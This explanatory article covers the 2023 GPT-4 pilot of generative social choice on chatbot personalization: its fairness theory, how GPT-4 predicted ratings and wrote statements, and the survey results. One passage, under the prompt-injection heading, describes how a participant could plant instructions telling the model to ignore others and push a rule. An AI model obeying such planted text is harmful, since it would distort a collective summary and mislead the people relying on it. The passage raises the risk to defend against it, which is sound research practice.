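# The GPT-4 pilot of generative social choice on chatbot personalization, by Manuel Wüthrich and colleagues

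## The question and the method, up to September 2023

Generative social choice is a method for summarizing what a large group of people think about an open question. Participants answer in their own words, a language model drafts statements from their answers, and a voting procedure selects a few of them as the summary, so that every sizeable body of opinion gets its share of the statements. Seven researchers introduced the method in 2023. In November of that year, they reported a pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to the person using them. The language model GPT-4 condensed the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements, and 100 other residents then rated the result.

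Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, usually in an election with a short list of options fixed in advance. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the limits of a fixed list with the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Intermediate arrangements may have had more support than either, but they were not on the ballot. Letting a language model write new options removes the fixed list, but people gave their views before those options existed, so how they would have voted on them has to be predicted.

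The pilot began with a grant program. In May 2023 OpenAI, in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. It encouraged teams to choose questions that a plain yes or no could not adequately answer. One question on its list was how far assistants like ChatGPT should adapt to a user's tastes and preferences, followed by "What boundaries, if any, should exist in this process?" OpenAI said it cared more about progress in the methods than about the answers. It expected each prototype to involve at least 500 participants, but the pilot's two samples total 200. OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and the generative social choice team was among the ten winners.

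Six of the seven researchers were at Harvard: Sara Fish, David Parkes, Ariel Procaccia, Gili Rusak, Itai Shapira and Manuel Wüthrich. Paul Gölz was at the Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute. The paper lists them alphabetically without describing their individual contributions, so the credit belongs to the team. The paper has three versions, dated September 2023, November 2023 and March 2025, each with different experiments.

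### Wüthrich's earlier work: choosing among existing comments

Wüthrich came to the subject from robotics, reinforcement learning and Bayesian statistics, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' profile *Manuel Wüthrich*, and moved to Harvard with an interest in group decisions. There Wüthrich and Procaccia, with three others, worked on a problem on Polis, an open-source platform where participants submit short comments and agree or disagree with one another's. Polis displays the comments with the most support among the people who saw them. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that such a list can leave out the comments supported by a minority, even a very large one. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, only the majority's comments make the list.

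They addressed this by treating comments as candidates for a committee and borrowing fairness conditions from the theory of committee elections. With *n* voters and *k* seats, a group of *n/k* voters is large enough to claim a seat. Justified representation (JR) requires that whenever all voters in such a group approve the same candidate, at least one of them approves someone on the committee. Extended justified representation (EJR) applies to larger groups as well. If a group is ℓ times as large and all its voters approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ committee members.

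Most of the possible votes on Polis are never cast. In a Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing rules, the average participant voted on 10.57 of the 197 comments. Halpern and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that uses earlier votes to decide which comments to show the next participant. They simulated it on 39 problems built from 13 Polis discussions, filling in the missing votes by statistical inference. With each simulated voter seeing only 20 comments, their best algorithm passed a sufficient test for EJR in 83% of cases. Picking the most-approved comments passed in 62% of cases, although it had access to every vote. All these procedures can only select from comments that participants wrote.

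### Two queries, and the tests of September 2023

The new project kept the idea of a committee but allowed any well-formed statement on the topic as a candidate. The output is a *slate*, a fixed number of statements that together should represent the population. Nobody can list all possible statements or collect votes on them, so the procedure relies on two kinds of query. A *discriminative query* is a request to predict how highly one participant would rate a given statement, and a *generative query* is a request for a new statement that suits a given group as well as possible. The team could not prove theorems about GPT-4 itself, so they proved results that hold if both kinds of query are answered perfectly, then measured how close GPT-4 came to that ideal.

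In the September version, Fish and colleagues used yes-or-no approvals and two processes, one for each of the older fairness conditions. In the JR process, they query for a statement that as many people as possible would approve, set aside everyone who approves it, and repeat with the rest. The EJR process is designed to give large groups several statements each. It may return to the same people repeatedly, so it needs a harder generative query, for a statement that the group would approve and that differs from those already chosen.

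The researchers tested GPT-4 on three existing discussions: a Polis discussion about the minimum wage in Seattle, another about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and a Reddit thread on global warming. For the discriminative query, GPT-4 predicted whether a person would approve other statements after reading a little of what that person had written and, on the Polis data, some of their votes. The researchers balanced the test so that giving the same answer every time would score 50%.

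| Discussion | What GPT-4 had on each person | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle minimum wage | 1 comment, 2 votes | 69.2% |
| Bowling Green | 1 comment, 2 votes | 57.0% |
| Bowling Green | 3 comments, 20 votes | 72.3% |
| Global warming | 1 comment | 84.0% |

The 57.0% is not far from guessing. GPT-4 did much better with more information, and when the researchers read through the errors, most seemed to come from material that was also too ambiguous for a human reader. Reddit does not publish who voted for what, so the researchers themselves judged which comments each commenter would feel represented by. The 84.0% therefore measures how well GPT-4 matched their judgments, which may differ from what the commenters would have said. The samples were also small, with 13, 20 and 15 people in the order of the discussions above.

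The generative query was harder to test because no real votes existed on the new statements. The researchers counted support using approvals predicted by GPT-4. By that count, its statements often had more support than the best-supported comment in the input and rarely had less, but GPT-4 had both written the statements and predicted their support. The Bowling Green comparison was also easy to win, because GPT-4 proposed investment in education, infrastructure and equal opportunities, which hardly anybody opposes, while residents had asked for things like a discount grocer downtown.

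An artificial puzzle allowed a more reliable test, because the researchers could compute the best answer. GPT-4 had to choose five of ten summer-school subjects to satisfy as many students as possible. It reached around 90% of the highest possible approval, compared with around 70% for random choices. Picking the subjects that students mentioned most often did about as well as GPT-4.

In full runs on the global-warming thread, the JR process never produced a slate that violated JR with respect to the participants' own comments. Random slates of four comments did so 35% of the time. A conventional version of the process, which could only pick from existing comments, also had no violations, so this test did not show an advantage for generating statements. GPT-4's statements did better on a finer measure, the share of people who approved at least one statement on the slate, though this again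 relied on predicted approvals.

The EJR process had trouble getting varied statements from GPT-4. In one trial on 15 comments from the thread, the researchers asked GPT-4 five times for a statement unlike its earlier ones. It returned five near-identical calls for combining technology with social change and cooperation, although the prompt banned anything resembling the previous statements. Over ten such requests, predicted approval stayed flat, whereas it should eventually fall if the statements really differ, because the popular ones run out. In a sample run of the full process, some people received several similar statements and others received none. The JR process was less prone to this because it drops people it has already satisfied, so its statements vary with the changing audience and the model doesn't need instructions to make them different.

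### Graded ratings and balanced justified representation

In the November version, Fish and colleagues kept the step that had worked, removing satisfied people after each round, and dropped the exclusion list. They replaced approvals with ratings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("perfectly") and adopted a new fairness condition. They also ran their own survey instead of using the borrowed discussions. In September they had announced a survey on AI regulation, but the one they reported was on chatbot personalization.

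With graded ratings, the generative query takes a group *S* and a number *r*:

$$\mathrm{Gen}(S,r)=\underset{\alpha\in\mathcal{U}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\max\nolimits_{(r)}\{u_i(\alpha)\mid i\in S\}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all possible statements, $u_i(\alpha)$ is person *i*'s rating of statement α, and $\max_{(r)}$ is the *r*-th highest rating in the group. The query returns the statement that maximizes this rating. If *r* equals the size of the group, that is the statement whose lowest rating is highest. If *r* is 1, it is the statement that gets the highest rating from any one person, whatever the others think.

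The new condition is balanced justified representation (BJR). A slate of *k* statements for *n* people satisfies it if there is some way ω of matching people to statements, with *n/k* people (rounded up or down) to each, such that no group *S*, statement α and threshold θ meet all of these conditions:

- *S* contains at least *n/k* people;
- everyone in *S* rates α at θ or higher;
- everyone in *S* rates the statement matched to them below θ.

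No group large enough to deserve a statement may agree on one that all its members rate at or above some threshold while each of them is matched to a statement they rate below it. This protection is modest, because a group has no complaint if even one member's matched statement reaches the threshold.

The even matching in BJR fixes a gap in JR. Suppose three people fill three places, two of them approve α and α′, and the other approves β and β′. The slate α, β, β′ satisfies JR, even though two thirds of the people get only one third of the places. BJR rules it out because each statement is matched to one person, so someone in the majority is matched to a β statement, and since *n/k* is 1, that person alone has a valid complaint. EJR also rules out this slate, but it adds up each person's ratings across the whole slate, which can favour vaguer statements. Suppose two people each rate a statement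 of their own at 3 and the other's at 0, and both rate two vaguer statements at 2. EJR requires the vague pair, which totals 4 for each person, while BJR requires the two specific statements. Fish and colleagues preferred specificity for a summary of opinion, but that choice depends on what the summary is for, and someone looking for common ground could reasonably prefer the vaguer pair.

### The greedy process and its guarantee

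A simple loop achieves BJR. Find the statement whose *n/k*-th highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible, add it to the slate, remove the *n/k* people who rate it highest, and repeat until the slate is full. Suppose four people have two places to fill, so that *n/k* is 2, and only three statements are possible:

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Second-highest, all four | Second-highest, persons 3 and 4 |
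|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The process picks A and removes persons 1 and 2. B scores highest with the two who remain, so the slate is A and B, leaving out the bland C. Ranking by average rating would have chosen A (2.25) and C (2.0) over B (1.75). That would have violated BJR, because persons 3 and 4 would have had nothing on the slate they rated above 2, although both give B a 3.

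To prove that the loop always works, take any group of at least *n/k* people who all rate some statement X at θ or higher, and look at the first round that removes one of them. The whole group was present when that round began, so X was available and at least *n/k* of the people remaining rated it at θ or higher. The query returns the best statement by this measure, so at least *n/k* of them also rate the chosen statement at θ or higher. The people removed are those who rate it highest, so the group's departing member rates it at θ or higher and the group has no complaint.

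The generative query must cover everyone not yet assigned a statement, which was a practical obstacle because the models of 2023 could process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues proved that no process can guarantee BJR if each generative query covers at most (*n/k*)(1 − 1/*k*) people, which is 16 for a population of 100 and a slate of five. They also proved that somewhat larger queries can still require an exponential number of calls. If opinions have enough structure, however, querying random samples achieves BJR with high probability, and the sample size need not grow with the population.

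More seriously, the proof needs perfect answers at both steps, finding the best statement and identifying the people who like it most. The team called such theorems future-proof because better models will answer more reliably. That is fair, but it gives no assurance about any particular model. In a follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, two of whom were among the original seven, write that the guarantees break down when the queries do not perform optimally. For high-stakes uses, the September version had already proposed returning the finished slate to the voters and adopting it only if their real votes, and any alternative statements they put forward, revealed no violation.

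## How GPT-4 predicted ratings and wrote statements

In the pilot, GPT-4 answered the queries that the proof assumes are answered perfectly. Fish and colleagues made one call to the model per prediction for the discriminative query. For the generative query, a single call produced unreliable statements, so they had GPT-4 write several candidates and used its predicted ratings to pick one. The slate therefore depends on those predictions at nearly every step.

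### Predicting a rating

GPT-4 predicted how the 100 people in the generation sample, whose written opinions were used to produce the slate, would rate new statements. Each person had answered open questions about chatbot personalization, rated six example statements from 0 to 4 and briefly explained each rating. GPT-4 therefore had much more information than in the September tests, where it sometimes had only one comment per person. The researchers put each person's responses into a structured record, with the free-text answers first and then the example statements, each followed by the person's rating and reasons. The new statement came last, and the record stopped where its rating should appear.

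A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Here the natural next token is a digit from 0 to 4, so the probabilities amount to a forecast of the rating. Fish and colleagues used the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{predicted rating}=\sum_{x=0}^{4}x\cdot p(x)$$

If GPT-4 gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the ratings 2, 3 and 4, the prediction is their probability-weighted average, 0.2 + 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.5. In ordinary use, the model would draw one of these ratings at random, returning 4 in six cases out of ten. The average keeps more information and almost eliminates ties. If 40 people had a predicted rating of 4, the process would have no good way to choose which 20 to remove.

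For these predictions the researchers mainly used the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI had trained to continue text but had not tuned on human feedback to act as an assistant. They chose it partly because OpenAI did not give access to token probabilities for the tuned version at the time. They were also concerned that tuning could bias the predictions, since Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had found that tuned models lean further than base models towards the opinions of certain demographic groups.

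### How accurate the predictions were

To test the predictions, the researchers hid one of a person's six ratings, left the other five in the prompt and had GPT-4 predict the missing one. Repeating this for every rating by all 100 people gave 600 predictions. Fish and colleagues reported that these were typically within one step of the true rating, and that the averages were pulled towards the middle of the scale. Some pull is to be expected, because a prediction for a true 4 can be too low but never too high. The figures in a later manuscript on the same pilot show how strong it was:

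| True rating | Average prediction (approximate) | Predictions within one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 29% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 74% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 85% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 81% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 45% |

"Within one step" is thus a fair description of GPT-4's predictions for the middle ratings but not for the extremes. When someone gave a statement a 0, GPT-4 predicted 1 or more in 71% of cases, and its average predictions for 0s and 1s were nearly the same.

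The pull towards the middle does no harm by itself, because the process uses only the order of the ratings. If GPT-4 predicted 2.8 for every true 4 and 2.5 for every true 3, the process would still choose the same statement and remove the same people with it.

Errors in the order do matter, and the spread of predictions in the manuscript allows a rough estimate of how common they are. For a randomly chosen true 4 and true 3, GPT-4's prediction is higher for the 4 about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a true 4 and a true 0, the figure is above 90%. GPT-4 was good at telling enthusiasts from opponents, but much less reliable at telling mostly satisfied people from fully satisfied ones. With a popular statement, many of the close comparisons are between people in those last two groups.

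The test statements also differed from the ones GPT-4 later had to judge. A single call to GPT-4 had produced all six without any information about what participants thought. Their proposals ranged widely and included avoiding personalization completely, making chatbots so personalized that they predict what users need, and always offering an opt-out. The 600 predictions pool all six statements, so some of the accuracy may come from GPT-4 recognizing that most people like an opt-out. Recognizing that would not help the process decide which 20 people like a given statement most. The candidates for the slate, which GPT-4 wrote to appeal to participants, were probably more alike and harder to tell apart. Nobody in the generation sample rated these candidates, so the test does not show how accurate GPT-4's predictions about them were.

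### Writing a statement

The researchers used GPT-4-32k for the generative query. This version could process about 32,000 tokens at once, which was too few for the full answers of 100 people. The researchers therefore had a language model condense each person's answers first, then gave GPT-4 a list of the condensed opinions.

The instructions described the participants as falling into subgroups of about equal size, with distinct views on which rules matter most. GPT-4 had to identify the most salient of these views and advocate it without summarizing the others. Each statement had to begin "The most important rule for chatbot personalization is", give a single concrete rule, justify it and illustrate it with an example, in at most 50 words. The five statements on the final slate exceed this limit, at 52 to 66 words. The list of opinions ended with an unfinished entry for "subgroup", which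 GPT-4 completed as if the subgroup were one more participant.

At first Fish and colleagues made one such call per query, but changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the participants changed the statement. With large groups, the statements tended to be "milquetoast", probably because GPT-4 wrote them to satisfy everyone. Changing *r*, the number of people the statement has to satisfy, had too little effect on the statements, and having GPT-4 reason step by step did not fix this.

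The weak response to *r* matters because *r* stays at 20 throughout the pilot while the group shrinks from 100 to 80, 60, 40 and finally 20. The first statement therefore has to appeal to only a fifth of the group, but the last has to appeal to everyone who remains. A model that writes the same kind of statement in both situations will do badly in at least one of them.

### The ensemble

The researchers' solution was an ensemble, a pool of candidate statements that GPT-4 wrote from different groups of participants. They used the discriminative query to predict how the remaining participants would rate each candidate, then chose the one with the highest 20th-highest prediction. The published prompt does not mention *r*, so the number comes into play only at this selection step. The candidates came from four sources:

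- Before the first round, the researchers divided the participants into clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar data points, and had GPT-4 write a statement for each. None of these four statements reached the slate.
- In every round, they made two calls covering everyone who remained. One had a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely next token. The other had a temperature of 1, at which it samples from its probabilities and the wording varies.
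- Every round also included a call on five people drawn at random from those remaining.
- Three more calls per round used groups of like-minded people, which the researchers found with a nearest-neighbor heuristic.

The nearest-neighbor heuristic starts from one randomly chosen person. It uses the discriminative query to rank the others by how much they would agree with that person's written opinions, then groups the person with the closest matches. In the pilot, one group included the five closest matches, another the ten closest, and a third the five closest from a random subset of 20 people. Because each group is already likely to agree, GPT-4 doesn't have to do the hardest part of the task when it writes a statement, which is finding a shared view among people with mixed opinions.

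Each round added six candidates. Earlier candidates stayed in the pool because keeping them required no further calls to the model, so by the fifth round GPT-4 had written 34 statements. Of the five chosen for the slate, four came from the nearest-neighbor heuristic and one from a call on all 60 people who remained in the third round. All but one were selected in the same round they were written, which suggests that the candidates adapted to the people who were left. Boehmer and colleagues also generated many candidates in their 2025 follow-up, again to make up for weak generation.

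### Comparing the sources

To find out whether the variety was worthwhile, Fish and colleagues imitated the fourth round of the process 50 times. Each time, they drew 40 of the 100 participants at random, took one statement from each of four sources, and looked for the statement whose 20th-highest predicted rating was highest. Three of the sources were part of the ensemble, and the fourth, a call on a single random person, served as a reference point. The shares in the last column come from the later manuscript.

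| Source | 20th-highest predicted rating | Draws in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors (6 people) | Always above 2.7 | 32% |
| All 40 people | More very good statements and fewer very bad ones than five random people, but more mediocre ones (2 to 2.8) | 30% |
| Five random people | Low ratings less common than with one person | 16% |
| One random person | Often below 2.8 | 22% |

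The nearest-neighbor heuristic was the most dependable source because it never produced a really unpopular statement. But it did not come first much more often than the others. It came first in 16 draws (32%), and the call on all 40 people came first in 15. With only 50 draws, shares like these could easily arise even if all four sources were equally likely to win.

Choosing the best of the four statements gave a 20th-highest rating above 3.2 in most draws, which no single source did. Fish and colleagues concluded that the sources complement one another. They may be right, but the best of four attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if all four come from the same source. The researchers did not compare the four sources with four attempts from one source, although they named this as a question worth studying. The experiment also used 40 random people, whereas the 40 who remain in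 the fourth round of a real run are those who were not satisfied by the first three statements, and they may be harder to satisfy with a single statement.

The researchers stopped there mainly because of cost. Each draw required predictions for 40 people on four statements, so the 50 draws took 8,000 predictions. At about 2,000 tokens per prediction and 3 cents per thousand tokens, that came to about $500. The researchers wanted to try larger groups, other values of *r* and more sources, and hoped that GPT-4-turbo, which OpenAI had just announced at about a third of the price, would make this affordable.

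### Scoring by prediction

As in the September tests, GPT-4 both wrote the statements and predicted their ratings, so the scoring in this comparison is circular. A statement can win because people would like it or because GPT-4 overestimates how much they would like it, and readers can't tell which from its score. Suppose one statement has a true 20th-highest rating of 3, which GPT-4 predicts as 2.8, and another has a true 20th-highest rating of 2, which GPT-4 predicts as 3.1. The process would pick the second statement, which is worse, and the result would count as a success.

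A larger pool is more likely to contain a good statement, but also more likely to contain one that is chosen because its ratings were overestimated. Errors about individual people partly cancel out across a group of 40, but errors that affect everyone, such as a tendency to overrate a certain style of writing, do not. The nearest-neighbor heuristic may have benefited from the circularity more than the other sources, because it uses the same predictions to group participants. Some of its lead could reflect a good fit with GPT-4's predictions, which may not match the participants' real opinions.

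In the pilot's second survey, 100 new people rated the finished slate, which avoids the problem for the five winning statements. But nobody rated the rejected candidates, so the survey cannot show whether GPT-4 chose the best statements available.

### Prompt injection and bias

Fish and colleagues warned that the process was not ready for high-stakes use. They had not protected it against prompt injection, in which a participant puts instructions for the model in an answer. For example, someone could write that the model should ignore the other participants and advocate a particular rule. The step that condenses the answers might filter out such an instruction, or it might pass it on to the prompt used to write the statements.

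They also pointed to well-documented biases in language models against certain groups of people and certain viewpoints. Such a bias could affect either query. If GPT-4 underestimated how much one group likes the statements that suit it, those statements would seem less popular than they are and could lose to others. Unlike a pull towards the middle that affects everyone equally, a bias against one group changes the order of the predictions. The researchers suggested that better prompts or a different model might help, and wanted both problems studied before anyone deployed the process.

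In their later manuscript, they add that participants should have some recourse when GPT-4 misjudges their preferences, or when they can suggest a more popular statement than the one it wrote. In the November version, they describe a more elaborate safeguard that replaces each generative query with a round in which people and language models propose statements and the participants vote. The votes would decide which statement wins, so a statement could no longer win because GPT-4 overestimated its popularity. But participants would have to stay involved throughout, and the process would be harder to run with large groups.

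## The November 2023 survey and its results

Fish and colleagues ran two surveys on November 1 and 2, 2023, through Prolific, an online platform that recruits paid survey participants. The generation sample answered the first survey. In the second, a validation sample of 100 different people rated the five finished statements. The pilot's main result is that 93 of these 100 people had a statement that captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly".

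### The two surveys

Both samples consisted of US residents and closely matched the adult population by age, sex and race, according to Fish and colleagues. The largest gap was for Black residents, who made up 11% of each sample and 14% of the population. Prolific's categories did not record how many participants were Hispanic, and the researchers did not balance the samples by education or politics.

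The generation survey opened with a short introduction to chatbots and personalization, followed by three scenarios in which participants had to decide whether a chatbot should adapt its answer:

- A user asks for last week's news, and the chatbot knows that this user favors one political party and its news outlets. Should it focus on those outlets?
- A user who seems to suffer from depression asks about World War 2. Should the chatbot treat the subject more gently than usual?
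- A woman asks whether to drink red or white wine with fish, after mentioning nausea and fatigue in recent conversations. Should the chatbot bring up the possibility that she is pregnant?

Participants then answered five open questions, although the researchers count only four. They discussed the trade-offs of personalization using two new scenarios of their own, and proposed rules that all chatbot companies would have to follow. They also gave the best arguments for and against those rules, and listed anything they would have liked to ask an expert. The researchers offered a $2 bonus for thoughtful answers. Finally, participants rated GPT-4's six example statements.

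The validation survey was much shorter. It had the same introduction but omitted the scenarios and open questions. Participants rated to what extent each of the five statements on the slate captured their "full opinion regarding chatbot personalization" and briefly explained each rating.

### The five statements

Each statement on the slate has a rule, a reason and an example:

| No. | The most important rule | Reason | Example |
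|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give users control over the extent of personalization and the data they supply | Autonomy, privacy and a personalized experience | Sharing dietary preferences with a health chatbot but withholding sensitive health data |
| 2 | Always let users choose whether the chatbot remembers their data | Privacy and control over one's own data | Avoiding unwanted vacation suggestions based on past travels |
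| 3 | Always put privacy and data security first | Protection of sensitive information, which builds trust | A health chatbot that needs explicit consent and guards against data breaches |
| 4 | Avoid false or misleading information | Reliability and trustworthiness | Accurate medical advice that could save lives |
| 5 | Emphasize privacy and require consent for data collection | Personal security and mental health | A health bot that risks violating privacy without proper safeguards |

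Statements 1, 2, 3 and 5 all combine privacy with user control, and only statement 4 is about truthfulness. (The November text confuses some of the numbers, at one point listing statement 4 among those on privacy. The team's later manuscript corrects this.)

The researchers had not expected so much overlap, but a proportional method should repeat a theme that most people share. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one person who holds the opposite. A slate that gave both opinions equal space would misrepresent how common each one is. But when statements repeat a theme, readers learn less about the range of opinion. None of the five statements rejects personalization outright or argues for more of it.

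The slate also gives little guidance on the cases participants had considered. OpenAI had asked how far personalization should go, and four of the statements mostly leave that to the user. None of them settles whether a chatbot should raise a possible pregnancy with someone who asked about wine. Fish and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the truthfulness statement, which rules out misleading a depressed user but leaves open whether the chatbot should soften its answer.

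### Comparing the slate with the written opinions

The method's fairness guarantee applies to the people whose opinions go into the process, but the generation sample never rated the slate. To check that GPT-4 had not invented its themes, the researchers read this group's answers and labeled them by hand. They found that 61 people raised privacy or data security, 38 suggested user control, and 72 raised at least one of the two. Truthfulness came up in 48 people's answers, and 32 of those people also raised privacy or user control. The 100 participants therefore divide as follows:

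| Themes raised | People |
|---|---|
| Privacy or user control, but not truthfulness | 40 |
| Both truthfulness and privacy or user control | 32 |
| Truthfulness, but not privacy or user control | 16 |
| None of these | 12 |

This is good evidence that the themes came from the participants. Fish and colleagues also argued that 72 people could plausibly justify four of the five statements, but the counts are compatible with other slates too. People can mention a theme without considering it the most important one, so the 32 who raised both could have cared more about either. If they all cared most about truthfulness, that theme would have 48 supporters, enough for two statements at 20 people each.

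The researchers did not label every recurring theme, so the check could have missed a common concern that the slate left out. They did count 35 people who worried that a chatbot's information could cause direct harm, either because it was false or because it helped someone commit a crime or do other harm. The slate covers only the harm from false information.

### The ratings

After the validation sample had rated all five statements, the researchers matched 20 people to each one in the way that made the total of everyone's ratings as high as possible. They then looked at how each person had rated their assigned statement, the one to which they had been matched. The later manuscript gives the full breakdown:

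| Rating of the assigned statement | People |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 75 |
| Mostly | 18 |
| Somewhat | 6 |
| Poorly | 0 |
| Not at all | 1 |

Fish and colleagues read the explanations of the seven people who gave the lower ratings, to see whether the slate had missed a viewpoint. Four did not trust companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep data safe. Three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the privacy risks. At least three doubted that chatbots could identify the truth, or that people should rely on them for it. Some people raised more than one of these objections. The researchers considered the objections too varied to reveal a missing viewpoint. Seven people are also too few to be entitled to a statement under the fairness condition BJR, which requires a group of 20.

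They also argued that the slate probably satisfies BJR for the validation sample. A violation would require at least 20 people who all prefer some other statement to their assigned one. Nobody rated another statement on the slate higher, so the preferred statement would have to be new. The 75 people who chose "perfectly" cannot rate anything higher, which leaves only 25 people who could be in the group. At least 13 of any 20 of them rated their assigned statement "mostly", and BJR applies one threshold to the whole group, so all 20 would have to rate the new statement "perfectly".

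A statement that would achieve this is hard to imagine, and the argument is convincing if the ratings are taken at face value. But it depends heavily on the 75 top ratings. Someone who chose "perfectly" for a fairly general statement might have preferred a more specific one, but could not have shown this on a scale that ends at "perfectly". In the March 2025 version, the team used a seven-level scale to encourage finer distinctions.

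### What the 93% measures

Since nobody rated another statement above their assigned one, the 93% counts each person's best rating out of five. This is a reasonable measure for a slate, which should offer everyone at least one statement that suits them. But it tends to rise as statements are added, even if none of them is especially popular. Suppose each of five statements suits 25% of people "perfectly", and liking one has no bearing on liking another. The share of people with at least one perfect match is then

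$$1-(1-0.25)^5\approx 0.76,$$

which is about the share in the pilot. By the same calculation, 93% of people would have a statement they rated "mostly" or better if each statement reached that level with only 41% of them.

The real statements were not independent, because someone who cares little about privacy would probably rate all four statements about it low. Statements that appeal to the same people add less to the total, so each of the real ones was probably more popular than those in the illustration. The calculation shows only that a best-of-five score can be high without five very popular statements.

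The pilot did not collect ratings of a comparison slate, such as five statements that GPT-4 wrote in a single call, so the researchers could not tell how much the method contributed. The team added a comparison slate when they repeated the study on another topic in 2024. The closest thing to a comparison in the pilot is the example statement about always offering an opt-out, which GPT-4 wrote without seeing any participant's opinion. In the generation sample, 49 people rated it "perfectly" and three rated it "poorly" or "not at all".

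If one generic statement can do that well, a slate of five might come close to 75% without any elaborate process. Fish and colleagues caution that the two samples' ratings are not directly comparable, because the generation sample had spent much longer thinking about the topic. That could have made its members harder to please, so the validation sample might have rated the opt-out statement even higher.

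Privacy statements are also easy to endorse, because few people object to protecting sensitive information and the survey did not ask what they would give up for it. Participants in the validation sample had read only a short introduction before rating the statements, so some may have had no settled opinion until they read them. Yet 75 participants reported that a statement of about 60 words captured their full opinion perfectly. A harder test would have included statements with an explicit trade-off, for example that chatbots should forget everything by default even if this makes them less useful.

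### Whether the groups really differed

Fish and colleagues saw it as a good sign that the matching could give everyone a statement they rated as highly as any other. If many people had preferred the truthfulness statement, for instance, the limit of 20 people per statement would have forced some of them to accept one they rated lower.

Such a perfect fit would be surprising if everyone had a single favorite, because exactly 20 people would have to favor each statement. Even if the five statements were equally popular, that would happen by chance in only about one in 7,000 surveys. Many people must therefore have given their highest rating to two or more statements. Each statement begins by naming "the most important rule", so people who rated two of them "perfectly" were probably endorsing the statements' general sentiment more than their exact claims.

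The researchers also found that each group clearly preferred its assigned statement to the other four. They concluded that opinions vary across the population and that the slate accurately represents this variety. But they had used the same ratings to form the groups, which would produce much of this pattern by itself. If 100 people rated the statements by rolling dice, and the researchers matched each person to a statement for which that person had rolled a high number, every group would seem to prefer its own statement.

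Some of the differences may still be real. Fish and colleagues report that people often gave quite different ratings to the four privacy statements, and the statements differ in emphasis. The researchers could have separated real preferences from chance by asking people to rate the statements again a few weeks later and checking whether each group still preferred its own.

### From 100 people to the United States

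The 95% confidence interval is roughly 86% to 97% for the 93% figure, and about 66% to 82% for the 75% who chose "perfectly". These intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the 100 participants were a random draw from the population, but they were people who had signed up to take paid surveys online. Matching the sample to the population by age, sex and race does not remove other differences, such as how comfortable people are with technology or with sharing their data.

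According to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*, many other teams in OpenAI's grant program found that public opinion could change from one day to the next, and that difficulty reaching the right participants could skew results. The pilot's surveys took place over two days, so they cannot show how stable the opinions were.

Boehmer and colleagues later wrote that the slate "faithfully represents" the US population's views on chatbot personalization. One set of 100 ratings cannot establish that, particularly without a comparison slate. In the same paper, they describe the original implementation as "largely a proof of concept", which fits the evidence better.

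### Did the survey steer people towards privacy?

Fish and colleagues found it noteworthy that so many participants raised privacy and user control, because to their understanding the introductory materials had not primed participants to do so. The survey text partly supports this. The words "privacy" and "consent" do not appear in the introduction, the scenarios or the open questions. One example statement called personalization "a ticking time bomb for privacy invasion", but participants saw it only after answering the open questions, so it cannot have affected the hand counts.

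In the open questions, the researchers asked participants for rules, particularly ones that "other people may not have thought of or may not agree with". Even so, 61 people raised privacy, which suggests the concern was widespread.

The survey's introduction came close to raising privacy. The researchers explained that a personalized chatbot could use earlier conversations and personal information such as a user's location or age, and soon afterwards wrote, "Other people believe that such personalization could be risky." In the scenarios, the chatbot drew on a user's political leanings, signs of depression and a possible pregnancy, all of which many people would want to keep private. The researchers also asked for rules that companies would have to follow, which invites people to think about restrictions.

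The claim that participants reached these themes independently is therefore too strong. Some prompting was unavoidable, since it is hard to explain personalization without mentioning personal data. To measure its effect, the researchers could have given half the participants harmless examples, such as a chatbot that remembers a favorite sports team, and compared how often each half mentioned privacy.

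The example statements may also have influenced the slate through GPT-4's predictions, which relied partly on each person's ratings of those statements. The popularity of the opt-out statement could therefore have raised the predicted ratings of other statements about user control. People in the validation sample never saw the example statements, but they did read the introduction, including the sentence about risk.

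### Chatbots that now remember

According to the introduction to both surveys, chatbots at the time did not remember past conversations or use personal information about their users. Participants were therefore giving opinions about a possible future product that few of them could have tried.

By 2026 this premise was out of date. For *Personalization in Practice*, researchers had people ask their own personalized chatbots a standard set of questions and share the answers. They found gaps between the personalization people wanted and what they got, and trade-offs with privacy and stereotyping. They note, for example, that people from different cultures may want a chatbot to consider their food preferences without giving them different job recommendations.

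Privacy has remained a concern, but stereotyping does not appear on the pilot's slate. One of the six example statements proposed a rule against assuming people's preferences from their demographics. The slate's privacy statements mainly concern which data a chatbot may collect and keep. People who use personalized chatbots every day may care just as much about which answers their data should be allowed to change, and a new survey could let them answer from experience.

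## The 2024 repeat on abortion and later tests of the method

On August 8 and 9, 2024, Fish and colleagues repeated the study with abortion as the topic. They added a comparison slate, which the pilot had lacked, made up of five statements that GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, wrote from a single prompt. People rated the slate from generative social choice only slightly higher. This study replaces the chatbot pilot in the March 2025 version of the paper.

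### A divisive topic and stricter checks

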